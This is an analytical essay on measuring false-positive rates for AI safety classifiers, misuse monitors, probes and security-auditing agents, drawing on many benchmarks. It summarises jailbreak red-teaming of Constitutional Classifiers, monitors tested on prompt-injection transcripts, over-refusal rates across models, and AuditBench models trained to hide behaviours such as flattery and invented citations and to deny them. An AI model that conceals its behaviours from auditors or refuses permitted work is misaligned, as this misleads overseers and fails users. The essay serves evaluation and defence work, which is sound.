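A genuine bank warning differs from a scam in length, politeness and many other features, so a filter might separate the two without detecting what makes the scam harmful. A *minimal edit* of a scam removes only the harmful element and keeps the other features the same. For a program with a security hole, the equivalent is the same program after a repair. Minimal edits therefore help test whether a filter responds to the harmful element, but few real messages look like them, so the false positive rate on them is a poor guide to the number of false alarms in practice.

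For agents that use tools, the wording of a request often doesn't settle whether it is harmful. *BLINDSPOT* (Asif, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) simulates long conversations in which an action can be allowed at first and forbidden later, for example because an approval has expired. Its controls are "safe twins", matched scenarios whose policy permits the action. Claude Opus 4.6 had an unsafe-completion rate of 4%, against 7% for Llama 3.3 70B, so a test of forbidden actions alone would favour Claude. But Claude also over-refused more often, at 17% against 10%. Across all 13 models, those with more unsafe completions also tended to over-refuse more (a rank correlation of about 0.87, calculated from the published rates), the opposite of the trade-off in OR-Bench. The paper describes its results as preliminary.

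The builder can also keep the request the same and change what the agent does. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) pairs transcripts of agents doing harm with "refusal twins", which are identical until the agent refuses. Monitors were allowed to flag at most 10% of the ordinary harmless transcripts. With most of the models tested, even monitors instructed to judge the agent's actions flagged 28% to 48% of the twins in which the agent refused at the first harmful step. The paper counts these flags as false positives because the agent did nothing wrong, but a company that wants to know which users are attempting harm might count them as correct.

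### XSTest, an early paired test

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023), one of the best-known sources of harmless prompts, has 250 safe questions, 25 in each of ten types. They share vocabulary with unsafe questions, such as one about where to buy a can of coke. It also has 200 unsafe contrasts, made by changing as few words as possible in the safe questions. For example, a question about killing a Python process became one about killing a person. The unsafe questions are necessary because a model that answers everything would get a perfect score on the safe ones.

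The models tested are now obsolete, but their results show why it is useful to include both safe and unsafe prompts. Llama 2, with its original system prompt, fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and partly refused another 21.6%. Mistral 7B fully refused only 0.8%, but it also complied with even the most unsafe prompts.

GPT-4 fully refused 16 of the safe questions (6.4%). Thirteen of these asked for private details about fictional characters, such as James Bond's social security number. The refusal rate was 52% for that type of question and about 1% for the other nine types combined, so the overall rate describes neither group.

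### Measuring refusals on live traffic

Users rarely make requests like asking for James Bond's social security number, so developers need to measure refusals on ordinary traffic to learn how often they will bother people. Anthropic did this for its Constitutional Classifiers, which screen conversations with Claude models for help with weapons of mass destruction.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which 405 people were invited to attack a prototype. In an estimated 3,000 hours or more, nobody found a universal jailbreak, a way of prompting that would get detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. A test using only attacks would have made the prototype look excellent, even though it also refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, which made it unusable.

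An improved version for the same task refused about 1.74%. A version that covers only chemical weapons blocked over 95% of a separate set of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model without classifiers. On 5,000 randomly chosen conversations, it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more refusals.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested a successor in a *shadow deployment*, which runs a detector on live traffic without letting it block anything. The successor flagged 0.05% of queries from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. Some of the flagged queries may have been real attacks, so this rate is in practice an upper limit on the false positive rate.

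The paper compares its final system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the earlier 0.38%. The fairer comparison is probably with the paper's own version of the older design, which refused only 0.073% of production traffic. Two other systems in the paper refused slightly less than the final one, at 0.036% and 0.038%, but they needed more compute or were easier to break.

Developers without live traffic often use a public chat log such as WildChat, which is a rough substitute. Cunningham and colleagues calibrated the older design and one of its replacements to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, but the two designs refused 0.073% and 0.038% of production traffic, respectively.

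### One detector, several false-positive rates

A false-positive rate applies only to the kind of harmless case used to measure it. *The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026) gives an extreme example. Schwarz trained *probes*, simple classifiers that read a language model's internal activity, to separate harmful requests from harmless ones, and set each probe's threshold to catch about 95% of harmful requests from a standard collection. He then tested the probes on 70 pairs of requests with the same topic and similar phrasing. One request in each pair asked for harmful help, and the other asked for help with legitimate work.

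The probe for Llama 3.1 8B flagged all 70 harmful requests, but it also flagged 69 of their 70 harmless counterparts. It flagged none of XSTest's 250 safe prompts, so a paper that used only XSTest as a control would have reported a nearly perfect detector.

| Detector | Harmless cases | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Schwarz's probe for Llama 3.1 8B | XSTest's safe prompts | 0% |
| Schwarz's probe for Llama 3.1 8B | Same-topic twins | 98.6% |
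| Constitutional Classifiers, chemical weapons | Random Claude.ai conversations | 0.38 points more than without them |
| Constitutional Classifiers, chemical weapons | Users' conversations about chemistry | 3.4 points more than without them |
| Constitutional Classifiers, chemical weapons | Chemistry questions from MMLU | 1.50% |
| Constitutional Classifiers, chemical weapons | Harder chemistry questions from GPQA | 26.05% |

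Averaging such rates without weights produces a number that describes only the builder's mix of controls. With weights from a real service, the average is useful. Suppose that a tenth of the harmless questions to a chemistry tutor resemble GPQA and the rest resemble MMLU. The FPR is then

0.1 × 26.05% + 0.9 × 1.50% = 4.0%

If half of them resemble GPQA, it is 13.8%.

Even a correctly weighted average can hide a group of users who face constant false alarms. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) points out that limiting the overall rate does not limit the rate in the worst group. A developer can instead set a separate limit for each kind of control. For example, Sharma and colleagues chose thresholds that allowed an increase of at most 0.5 points on multi-turn WildChat conversations, an FPR of at most 5% on single-turn ones, and an increase of at most 5 points on OR-Bench.

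### SITO without its harmless half

Tuzhykov's SITO is detailed enough to analyse twice, first with only its harmful cases and then with the harmless ones added. It has 2,332 messages and conversations, 1,179 harmful and 1,153 harmless, all written by language models. They are in English, Ukrainian and mixed language, and cover six categories, from payment fraud to bullying.

Tuteliq, which sells the system under test, engaged ImproveIT Solutions for the study, and ImproveIT commissioned and funded it. Tuteliq provided free access and could correct factual errors, but had no editorial control.

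The label depends on whether a moderator should be alerted. A message is labeled harmful if it is the harmful act itself, if a victim describes harm that is still happening, or if a third party reports a specific ongoing incident. Warnings, accounts of incidents that are over, and ordinary messages are labeled harmless.

Suppose that only the harmful half existed.

| Who is speaking | Flagged | Recall |
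|---|---|---|
| Perpetrator | 774 of 814 | 95.1% |
| Victim of ongoing harm | 232 of 258 | 89.9% |
| Third party reporting ongoing harm | 68 of 107 | 63.6% |
| All | 1,074 of 1,179 | 91.1% |

A platform that relies on bystanders to report abuse would learn from the recall results that the system misses more than a third of their reports, at least without Tuteliq's special settings for such reports, which Tuzhykov didn't test. Recall also depended on which model wrote the case. It was 93.6% for Claude, 89.5% for Gemini and 67.9% for Qwen, although Qwen wrote only 28 of the harmful cases. Claude and Gemini wrote nearly all of the benchmark, so the overall figure may overstate recall on text in other styles.

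Testing on the harmful half alone would also make any change that flags more messages look like an improvement. For example, lowering the threshold until the system caught every third-party report would seem to have no downside.

### SITO with its harmless half

| Harmless cases | Flagged | False-positive rate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal edits of harmful cases | 10 of 171 | 5.8% | 3.2% to 10.4% |
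| Legitimate messages on the same topic | 8 of 624 | 1.3% | 0.7% to 2.5% |
| Warnings and educational texts | 0 of 133 | 0% | 0% to 2.8% |
| Accounts of past incidents | 0 of 126 | 0% | 0% to 3.0% |
| Unrelated everyday messages | 0 of 99 | 0% | 0% to 3.7% |

These rates rule out indiscriminate flagging. Even on minimal edits, the system flagged only about one case in 17. They also help to explain the lower recall on Qwen's text. The FPR was 7.7% on Qwen's harmless cases, compared with 0.7% on Claude's and 2.3% on Gemini's. This suggests that the system is worse at telling harmful from harmless in Qwen's text, because if it were only more cautious about flagging unfamiliar text, false alarms should have fallen too. However, the 7.7% comes from only 2 flags in 26 cases.

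The overall FPR is 1.6%, but more than half of the harmless cases are same-topic messages, a higher share than in any real platform's traffic. If most of a platform's harmless messages are unrelated everyday chat, its FPR depends mainly on the last row of the table. That row has only 99 cases because the builder sensibly focused on difficult ones.

The label rule also affects both rates. Some platforms might not want an alert when a third party reports harm. Moving the 107 third-party reports to the harmless half would raise recall from 91.1% to 93.8%, but it would also raise the FPR from 1.6% to 6.8%, because the system flagged 68 of them. Anyone testing on only the harmful half would see recall improve but miss the rise in FPR.

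For English, Tuzhykov also calculated how low precision could be at three assumed prevalences. Each bound uses the lower end of the recall interval and the upper end of the FPR interval.

| Category (English) | Recall | FPR | Lowest precision at 1% prevalence | At 5% | At 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment fraud | 84.9% | 0% | 19.5% | 55.7% | 72.7% |
| Money-mule recruitment | 94.1% | 1.7% | 12.8% | 43.4% | 61.8% |
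| Social engineering | 92.5% | 4.3% | 8.3% | 32.1% | 49.9% |
| Romance scams | 85.5% | 0% | 20.0% | 56.5% | 73.3% |
| Gambling harm | 85.6% | 0% | 20.0% | 56.6% | 73.4% |
| Bullying | 89.1% | 1.7% | 11.9% | 41.4% | 59.9% |

The two categories with the highest recall, money-mule recruitment and social engineering, have two of the three lowest bounds on precision, so ranking the categories by recall alone would be misleading.

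The bounds are deliberately pessimistic. With the observed rates, precision at 1% prevalence is between 18% and 36% in the three categories with false alarms, and 100% in the other three. But the 100% comes from only 115 to 118 harmless cases per category, too few to rule out an FPR of 3.2%. At that rate, about four flags in five would be wrong.

### Checking that the harmless cases are harmless

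Minimal edits are easy to get wrong, because the writer has to remove everything harmful while changing very little. In SITO's first version, a separate language model, used as a judge, classified 38 of Gemini's 71 minimal edits as still harmful, compared with 4 of Claude's 90. Tuzhykov wrote stricter instructions, regenerated those cases, and personally reviewed every case where the judge's verdict differed from the label or was uncertain.

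Without that check, the benchmark would have counted correct flags as false positives. If 38 of the final 171 minimal edits had still been harmful, a detector with 91% recall would have flagged about 35 of them, and its apparent FPR on minimal edits would have been around 25% instead of 5.8%.

The final set may still contain some of these errors. The system flagged 7 of the 36 minimal edits originally written in Ukrainian and 3 of the 111 originally written in English. Tuzhykov can't tell whether the Ukrainian edits kept more of the harmful content or the system classifies them less accurately. Only one person labelled the cases, and a second labeller might have helped to settle this.

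Schwarz checked his pairs more thoroughly, reviewing every one by hand. A language model that saw neither his labels nor the probes' scores then agreed with 94.2% of the labels. Removing the 18 of 450 pairs with a direct disagreement barely changed the results. As with the positive cases, an audit should cover all of the controls or a random sample of them, not only the ones that a detector got wrong.

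### How many harmless cases are enough

By the rule of three, showing that the false positive rate is at most about 0.1% requires 3,000 controls with no flags. XSTest's 250 safe prompts are far too few for that. For the probes that flagged none of them, Schwarz gives an upper limit of 1.5%, slightly above the rule of three's 1.2% because he uses a two-sided interval.

A good detector can also easily fail a test with exactly 3,000 controls by bad luck. If its true FPR is 0.02%, a fifth of the allowed maximum, it still has only a 55% chance of raising no flags in 3,000 cases. A larger test that allows a few flags makes that failure less likely.

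| Flags allowed | Controls needed to bound the FPR at 0.1% | Chance that a detector with a true FPR of 0.02% passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 55% |
| 1 | 4,700 | 75% |
| 2 | 6,300 | 87% |
| 5 | 10,500 | 98% |

Before running the test, the builder has to set the number of flags allowed. Adding controls until the result looks good makes the bound invalid.

Collecting thousands of controls is realistic for ordinary traffic, since people need to read only the few messages the detector flags. It is much less realistic for minimal edits, because someone has to write and check each one. With 300 minimal edits, the lowest possible upper bound on the false positive rate is about 1%, and the bound is weaker if many of the edits come from the same few originals. But a few dozen are enough to show the problem with a detector like Schwarz's Llama probe, which flags nearly all of them.

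### Scoring pairs

When each harmful case has a harmless partner, the builder can give credit only if the detector flags the harmful case and does not flag the harmless one. A detector that always flags or never flags then scores zero. One that flags each case at random with probability q scores q(1 − q) on average, which is at most 25%. On SITO's minimal edits, Tuteliq Detect classified both cases correctly in 139 of 149 pairs (93.3%).

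If a paper reports only recall R and the false-positive rate F on the two halves, the pair score is at least R − F and at most the smaller of R and 1 − F. For Schwarz's Llama probe, both limits are 1.4%, so the pair score is exactly that, or one pair in 70. For his Qwen 2.5 32B probe, which flagged 66 of the harmful requests and 48 of the harmless ones, the pair score is between 26% and 31%.

Pair *ranking* is a much easier test, and people could easily confuse the two. It requires only that the harmful member of each pair get the higher risk score. The Llama probe ranked 58 of its 70 pairs correctly (83%), and the Qwen probe 65 (93%). But a live filter scores each message without its partner and compares the score with a threshold that is the same for every topic. A harmless question about malware can score lower than its harmful partner and still score higher than a harmful question about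 something else.

Choosing a better threshold didn't solve this. When Schwarz refitted the thresholds on some of the pairs and tested them on the rest, the average of the miss rate and the false-positive rate was still 23% to 33%. Training new classifiers on matched pairs reduced the average error to 4% to 11% for the three models he tried. The internal activity did contain the distinction, but probes trained on ordinary harmful and harmless requests didn't detect it.

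A pair score doesn't show which of the two errors the detector made, so it is best to publish it alongside recall and the false positive rate.

### Comparing detectors at the same false-alarm rate

If one detector has higher recall and another has fewer false alarms, it isn't obvious which is better at telling harmful cases from harmless ones. In a *matched* comparison, evaluators adjust the detectors' thresholds until both flag the same share of harmless cases, and then compare recall.

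Some detectors can't keep their false positive rate (FPR) within a reasonable limit. Pramod and colleagues measured recall at an FPR of at most 10%. One monitor, which judged the text of the whole transcript, couldn't get its FPR below 63% on prompt injection. The harmless transcripts in that test contained the same hidden instruction as the harmful ones, but the agent ignored it. On another kind of attack, where the harmless transcripts contained different requests from the harmful ones, the same monitor had a recall of 95.6% within the 10% limit.

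The harmless cases used to choose the threshold should also be different from those used to measure the result. Pramod and colleagues used the same cases for both. When they instead chose thresholds on separate cases, the share of attacks that one group of monitors flagged at the right moment fell by about 12 percentage points on average.

Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, used a matched comparison to test the popular idea that a model's internal activity may indicate that a request is harmful even when the model answers it. If so, a monitor that reads this activity could catch harmful requests that the model fails to refuse.

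Mishra and colleagues tested 38 monitors on 15 models, using 1,712 harmful and 536 harmless prompts. They made the prompts by disguising existing requests, for example by giving a harmful request a respectable purpose or adding violent words to a harmless one. To compare the monitors with a model's own refusals, which have no threshold to adjust, they set each monitor's threshold to flag exactly as many harmless prompts as the model refused. The typical model refused 4.5% of the harmless prompts and 32% of the harmful ones.

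The results depended on where the monitor read the model's activity. Monitors that read it at the end of the user's request were mostly independent of the model's decision to refuse, but caught no more than the refusals did. One of them, the published version of a monitor called Latent Guard, caught only 23% of the harmful prompts and did worse than the refusals in 13 of the 15 models. Moving the same monitor to the point just before the reply raised the figure to 44%. (The median improvement over a model's own refusals was 7 points, less than the gap between 44% and 32% suggests.)

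Mishra and colleagues argue that the later position did better because the monitor was reading the model's decision, not judging harm independently. To show this, they looked at prompts that one model refused and another answered. A monitor that judges only the prompt would give the same verdict for both models, so it could match only one of their decisions. Every monitor that clearly beat the refusals followed its own model's decision on these prompts.

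A monitor that copies the model's refusal decisions can still outperform them, because its score also picks up cases where the model nearly refused. The gain was also partly an artefact, because the study counted refusals by searching for standard phrases and missed those worded differently. In an audit of 135 replies to harmful prompts that the search had counted as answers, only 13 gave harmful help. Llama Guard 3, a separately trained safety classifier, caught 39.5% without reading the model's activity, so an independent check can do better than refusals.

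The conclusion holds for this mix of harmless prompts, but not for every kind in it. One monitor that read the end of the request did about as well as the refusals on the full mix. When Mishra and colleagues matched the false-alarm rates using only the 236 harmless prompts with alarming words, the monitor caught 47 percentage points more than the refusals. But at that threshold it flagged 59% of the other harmless prompts, which looked like jailbreaks, while the models refused 4% of them. Cunningham and colleagues found a milder version of this problem. After they matched the false-alarm rates of a probe and a larger classifier on WildChat, the probe stopped almost as many attacks but flagged more harmless scientific requests.

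The matching is also imprecise. The typical model refused about 24 of the 536 harmless prompts, so the interval for its false-alarm rate is roughly 3% to 7%. That is precise enough to show that the published Latent Guard did worse than the refusals in most models, but not to distinguish between monitors whose recall differs by one or two percentage points.

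## Scoring detectors when the harmless cases cannot be listed

Negative controls work only if someone can certify them as harmless. That is easy for a text message but rarely possible for a large program, because real software contains flaws that nobody has found. If an agent reports a flaw that isn't on a benchmark's list, the report may be a false alarm or a new discovery. Counting every such report as an error would penalise agents for finding real flaws that the list omits.

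*ABSENTIA* (Duarte, Oke and colleagues, 2026) builds a benchmark from 25 real web applications with a median of 151,000 lines of server code. It uses recall as its main measure because nobody can list the safe code in an application that may contain undisclosed vulnerabilities. Even a short function can be hard to label. For example, a function that returns an invoice to any logged-in user who enters its number is correct if all users are meant to share the invoices, but it is a serious security hole if each invoice belongs to one account.

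### EVMbench and its unlisted findings

OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) presents a benchmark that OpenAI and the investment firm Paradigm built to test agents on *smart contracts*, programs that hold and transfer money on a blockchain. In its detect mode, an agent audits a project's code and writes a report. A language model then checks whether the report contains each vulnerability on a list. At release, the list had 120 vulnerabilities from 40 audits, most of them public contests in which independent auditors compete to find flaws. The main score is recall.

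OpenAI acknowledges that it can't reliably tell whether an additional finding is a false positive or a real flaw that the human auditors missed, so additional findings don't affect the score. OpenAI also observed that agents sometimes stop after finding one issue. Telling an agent to keep going would probably raise recall, but the score wouldn't show how many of the new reports were wrong.

Peng, Wu and Zhou (2026), in *Re-Evaluating EVMBench*, repeated the test with 26 configurations, which varied the model, the software that runs it and the amount of reasoning. The best configuration, which used Claude Opus 4.6, found 57 of the 120 vulnerabilities (47.5%), close to the original best of 45.6%. They kept the original scoring, which doesn't penalise false positives. Peng and colleagues point out that an agent that reports 20 findings, only 3 of them real, would create more work than it saves.

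They also conclude that the rankings are unstable, which is partly right. They tested eight configurations on 22 real attacks that happened after all the models were released. Gemini 3.1 Pro with custom tools fell from second of 26 on EVMbench to last of eight, although its score of 6 out of 20 has a wide interval, from 15% to 52%. GLM-5's reported rise from 25th to 7th mostly reflects the shorter list, since among the same eight configurations it was last on EVMbench and second from last on the real attacks. Claude Opus 4.6 came first on both. Most configurations ran only once, so small differences in score mean little.

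The language model that grades the reports also makes some mistakes. Peng and colleagues gave the original grader, GPT-5, 120 findings altered so that they no longer described the right flaw, and it accepted three. At that rate, an agent that missed 60 vulnerabilities would gain one or two undeserved points. The altered findings came from the benchmark's own audit reports, not from agents, so the test doesn't show whether a very long list of findings would get more undeserved credit.

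### When the listed flaws are disputed

Some of the vulnerabilities on EVMbench's list may not be real. OpenZeppelin (2026), a company that audits smart contracts, reviewed part of the dataset and judged that at least four vulnerabilities listed as high severity can't be exploited.

| Listed flaw | Why OpenZeppelin says it fails |
|---|---|
| Subtracting too large an amount produces a huge balance, which an attacker can withdraw | The contract's version of the Solidity language cancels the transaction instead |
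| A user cancels an order twice and gets two refunds | The first cancellation erases the order's owner, and the contract won't cancel an order without one |
| An attacker reuses a payment voucher on another network | The voucher's signature is valid on only one network |
| An attacker starts new withdrawals before the first has finished, and drains the pool | Each withdrawal still reduces the attacker's balance, and the whole transaction fails if the balance runs out |

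These objections are specific enough for anyone to check against the code. OpenZeppelin has a commercial interest, since it was about to announce its own AI security work. Neither OpenAI nor Paradigm appears to have replied publicly. OpenAI has since changed the number of vulnerabilities in its announcement from 120 to 117 without explanation, which doesn't match the four disputed flaws.

If OpenZeppelin is right, an agent gains a point for reporting a subtraction error that can't happen, and an agent that correctly ignores it loses one. Such mislabelled positives reward detectors that over-flag. Four wrong labels out of 120 can change a score by at most 3.3 percentage points. In Peng and colleagues' results, Claude Opus 4.6 would stay first even if it lost four points, because the next configuration scored only 45. But the configurations ranked 5th to 16th scored between 30 and 37, so four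 points could reorder many of them.

The error rate in the rest of the list may differ, because OpenZeppelin reviewed only audits dated after August 2025, and all four disputed flaws come from Tempo, a payments blockchain whose code OpenAI added to the contest material.

### Running the detector on the repaired version

Nobody can certify a whole application as safe, but its maintainers can repair a known flaw. If a detector still reports that flaw in the repaired version, the report is a false positive. Repaired versions are the best substitute for a set of harmless cases, because they provide one known negative for every positive.

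Duarte and colleagues used such controls in BAC-BENCH. It contains 30 published flaws in access control (the rules about who may see or change what), each with the fixed version of the code. As in pair scoring, a detector gets full credit only if it reports the flaw in the vulnerable version and not in the fixed one.

They built the benchmark to test ABSENTIA, a system that directs language-model agents through an application. ABSENTIA first maps the application's *routes*, the addresses where it accepts requests. An agent then takes one route at a time, lists the properties the route should guarantee, and looks for a request that would violate each one. In the invoice example, the agent might infer that only the owner should see an invoice, and then describe how another user could get it.

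ABSENTIA found 19 of the 30 flaws, but it still reported two of them after the repair, so its score fell to 17. An agent that used the same model without this procedure found three and reported none of them after the repair. Semgrep, a widely used rule-based scanner, produced 6,398 findings on the vulnerable versions, about 213 per flaw tested, but found none of the 30. Producing many reports isn't enough to score well on BAC-BENCH, because a report counts only if it describes the specific flaw.

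The two failures out of 19 suggest that ABSENTIA usually responds to the flaw itself, but the estimate is imprecise, with an interval for the failure rate of about 3% to 31%. The control also covers only the listed flaw. ABSENTIA produced an average of 77 reports per vulnerable version, and the paired score ignores any that describe something else.

A detector can also pass by luck if its output varies between runs. Duarte and colleagues ran ABSENTIA five times on each of eight smaller applications. Its result was the same every time for six of them, but it found the flaw in the seventh in four runs and the flaw in the eighth in three. A detector that reports a flaw in 80% of runs, whether or not the flaw has been fixed, would pass the paired test 16% of the time (0.8 × 0.2) by reporting the flaw in the original version and not in the fixed one. It is therefore best to run the detector several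 times on each version.

ABSENTIA's results on other tests show why a good paired score doesn't imply a low false-positive rate. The OWASP Benchmarks are artificial programs whose builders labelled every case as vulnerable or safe. On the cases involving injection, where an attacker's input changes what a program does, ABSENTIA caught 85% of the vulnerable cases in Python and 100% in Java, but it flagged 42% of the safe cases in Python and 62% in Java. A benchmark with only the vulnerable Java cases would have shown the perfect recall but not the false positives. With a stronger model, ABSENTIA flagged 14% of the safe Python cases and caught 95% of the vulnerable ones. These rates don't apply to access control in real applications.

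EVMbench could probably add repaired versions of its vulnerable code without much new work. In its patch mode, agents already try to fix vulnerabilities, and tests check whether the exploit still works, so builders could run the detect mode on the patched code that passes.

### Having the findings verified

Repaired versions can't show whether unlisted findings are correct, so estimating precision requires checking those findings against the code. Duarte and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 judge up to 20 randomly chosen reports from each configuration for each flaw in BAC-BENCH, without telling it which configuration had produced them.

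| Configuration | Listed flaws found | Average reports | Confirmed by the verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent without the procedure | 3 of 30 | 6 | 73.6% |
| One agent per route | 18 of 30 | 119 | 40.5% |
| ABSENTIA (one agent per route, which must describe a violation) | 19 of 30 | 77 | 50.8% |

The agent without the procedure has the highest precision, but it made few reports and missed nearly all the listed flaws.

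The verifier can also be wrong. A security researcher, one of the paper's authors, checked 100 of its decisions without seeing its answers. The researcher and the verifier both classified 73 of the reports as claims about access control, and they agreed on 85% of those, but the disagreements changed the comparison.

| | Reports checked | Confirmed by the verifier | Confirmed by the researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
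| One agent per route | 35 | 15 (43%) | 15 (43%) |
| ABSENTIA | 38 | 19 (50%) | 16 (42%) |

The counts follow from the published percentages. For the simpler configuration, the verifier's errors cancelled out. For ABSENTIA, the researcher rejected 5 of the 19 reports that the verifier had confirmed, and accepted 2 of the 19 it had rejected. One possible explanation is that ABSENTIA's reports are more persuasive, because each has to name a property and a request that violates it. Applying these error rates to the full set gives

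50.8% × 14/19 + 49.2% × 2/19 = 43%

ABSENTIA's precision is probably closer to 43% than 51%. The researcher checked only 38 reports, so the interval on the researcher's own figure is 28% to 58%, which is too wide to show whether the extra step improved precision. Duarte and colleagues say that the researcher's check didn't reproduce the improvement.

There is stronger evidence that the extra step cut the number of reports by about a third without losing recall. The verifier's results suggest that some of the discarded reports were correct, though. It confirmed about 40% of the 119 reports per application before the step, or 48, and about half of the 77 after it, or 39. The step may therefore have removed around nine apparently real flaws along with 33 doubtful ones.

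### Checking samples of what was flagged and what was not

To find out what a detector missed, people have to inspect a sample of the cases it didn't flag, because verifying its findings covers only the cases it did. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) checked both kinds of case in a survey of the public registry for the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting language models to outside tools. A scanner searched 248,817 files from 14,353 tool servers for text patterns that suggest a security weakness and produced 4,719 findings.

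Kraishan had 294 of the findings labelled by hand, 42 for each of seven kinds of weakness. Of these, 165 were real, a precision of 56%. Precision was 93% for dependencies without a fixed version, which a pattern can recognise directly, but 17% for command injection, which depends on what the program later does with a piece of text.

The 56% average weights each kind of weakness equally, although some were much more common than others. Weighting each kind by the number of servers on which the scanner reported it raises the average to about 68%, because the most common kind, servers that accept connections without authentication, had a precision of 71%. A builder who samples equal numbers from each kind should publish both averages, or at least the counts needed to calculate the second.

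A single rater labelled all the cases and counted the ones they could not decide as false positives, so the precision estimate may be slightly low. The rater also checked 120 files in which the scanner had found nothing, and found a real issue in 2 (1.7%, interval 0.5% to 5.9%).

Kraishan reports a recall of 94% to 100% within the labelled sample, which is easy to misread. For one kind of weakness, the sample contained 33 correct findings and the 2 missed issues, so its recall was 33 out of 35. But the rater examined a much larger share of the findings than of the unflagged files. At least 244,000 files had no findings, and if 1.7% of them contain an issue, the scanner missed about 4,100. If 68% of its 4,719 findings are real, it found about 3,200. Recall across the scanned files would then be

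3,200 / (3,200 + 4,100) = 44%

Given the interval for the miss rate, recall could be anywhere from about 18% to 72%. This calculation is rough because it treats each affected file as one missed issue and assumes that the 120 files were a random sample. Kraishan is right that recall for the whole population can't be determined, because nobody knows how many issues the unscanned code contains. But the sample shows that recall in the scanned files is probably far below 94%.

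Even a small miss rate among unflagged files can imply low recall when real issues are rare. Estimating a miss rate of 1.7% to within half a percentage point would require reading about 2,500 unflagged files. An evaluator who can't read that many can sensibly report the miss rate with its confidence interval and leave out recall.

### Counting the findings

A benchmark builder who can't check any findings can still count them. Counting is the weakest substitute for precision, because a long list may be full of real flaws, but it takes almost no effort and makes over-reporting visible. In the table of BAC-BENCH results, two configurations found 18 and 19 of the listed flaws, so they would seem equally useful to a reader who saw only recall, but one made 119 reports and the other 77.

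The counts are easier to interpret relative to the size of the code. BAC-BENCH's applications average about 280 routes, so ABSENTIA made about 27 reports per 100 routes. The verifier didn't confirm about half of these, or roughly 13 per 100 routes. That figure gives a maintainer some idea of how much work to expect, but it isn't a false-positive rate, because nobody knows how many routes are safe and several reports may concern the same route.

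Another option is to limit the number of findings that count. Each detector ranks its findings, and the builder measures recall within the first ten. A detector then can't improve its score by adding guesses after the tenth finding, though it can still guess within the first ten.

This could change the comparison on BAC-BENCH considerably. Duarte and colleagues note that ABSENTIA gives most of its reports the highest level of confidence, so a reader has little basis for choosing which to read first. If the reports were in random order and one of the 77 described the listed flaw, that report would be among the first ten 13% of the time. ABSENTIA would then find about 2 or 3 of the 30 flaws within ten reports, no more than the agent without the procedure, which found 3 with an average of six reports. The true figure is probably somewhat higher, because small applications produce fewer reports.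 But ABSENTIA's advantage depends on someone reading dozens of reports.

The limit on the number of findings should suit the task. EVMbench lists an average of three vulnerabilities per audit, so a limit of ten would leave room for some unlisted discoveries. A limit of three would penalize an agent that found real flaws the auditors had missed. Publishing recall at several limits avoids having to choose one, and saving the full reports lets other people verify them later.

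### AuditBench and the missing clean model

A similar problem arises when inspecting a language model. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models to have a hidden behaviour and not to admit it. There are 14 behaviours, including flattery, inventing citations and a subtle preference for Russia's interests, with four models for each. An investigator agent questions a model and submits up to ten predictions about its hidden behaviour. The agent succeeds if another language model judges any of them correct.

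The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of its attempts with ordinary chat access and in 58.0% with the best additional tool, which samples many continuations of text that isn't formatted as a chat.

Sheshadri and colleagues do not appear to have had the investigator audit any model without an implanted behaviour. They did test how often the original Llama 3.3 70B showed each behaviour, but that does not test the investigator. They also told the investigator that a behaviour was present, and to keep looking even if it was certain it had found it. The investigator therefore never has to determine whether a behaviour is present, which is the first question in a real audit.

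The 58.0% is the chance that the investigator, knowing that a behaviour has been implanted, names it within ten guesses, not the chance that a given guess is correct. If the investigator always made all ten guesses and each success came from a single one, only about 6% of its guesses were correct. A low share is expected when ten guesses are allowed, and it doesn't undermine the benchmark's main purpose of comparing tools under the same rules.

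The scores would be easier to interpret alongside a constant baseline, which is the score from submitting the same ten guesses for every model. Someone who knew the 14 behaviours could score 71% this way without questioning any of the models. The investigator isn't given the list of behaviours, but flattery, false citations and giving in to users are well-known faults of chat models. A standard list of ten guesses that happened to include five of the behaviours would score 36%, about the same as the investigator with ordinary chat access. Sheshadri and colleagues could find the real baseline by asking the investigator for ten predictions before it has seen the model.

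Guessing can't explain all the results. On the models that were easiest to audit, the best tool reached 86.6%, more than any fixed list of ten separate behaviours could achieve. On the same models, a tool that reads a model's internal activity raised the success rate for one behaviour, scepticism about AI regulation, from 1 in 16 attempts to 8 in 16.

As with software, an unlisted finding can be real. When Sheshadri and colleagues looked for behaviours they hadn't implanted in 11,060 transcripts of earlier audits, they found that some models finished their answers and then wrote the user's next message. This happened in about a fifth of the transcripts. They traced it to an error in the training data, which they corrected before retraining the models and repeating the experiments. Under the benchmark's scoring, an investigator would have received no credit for reporting this defect.

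The existing models can also serve as controls for each other. Only four of the 56 have implanted flattery, so the other 52 show how often the investigator predicts flattery that wasn't implanted. If it predicts flattery equally often for both groups, its successes on the four are probably guesses. This comparison needs only the saved predictions, but it would not show how often the investigator reports a hidden behaviour in a model with nothing implanted. Measuring that requires auditing the original Llama under instructions that allow the investigator to report no hidden behaviour. Llama may have faults of its own, so someone would have to check whether each reported behaviour can be reproduced. Sheshadri and colleagues did this for the other unplanned behaviours in their transcripts, and none appeared reliably in about 17,000 new responses.

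## Deciding whether recall is enough and wording the claim

A benchmark builder who can't add harmless cases or find a substitute for them can publish only recall. Whether recall is enough to choose a detector depends mostly on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm and on how rare harmful cases are.

### Why recall might come first

In *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2023) design warning systems for cars and robots. They make limiting false alarms a lower priority because a false alarm may be only an inconvenience, while a missed danger can be catastrophic.

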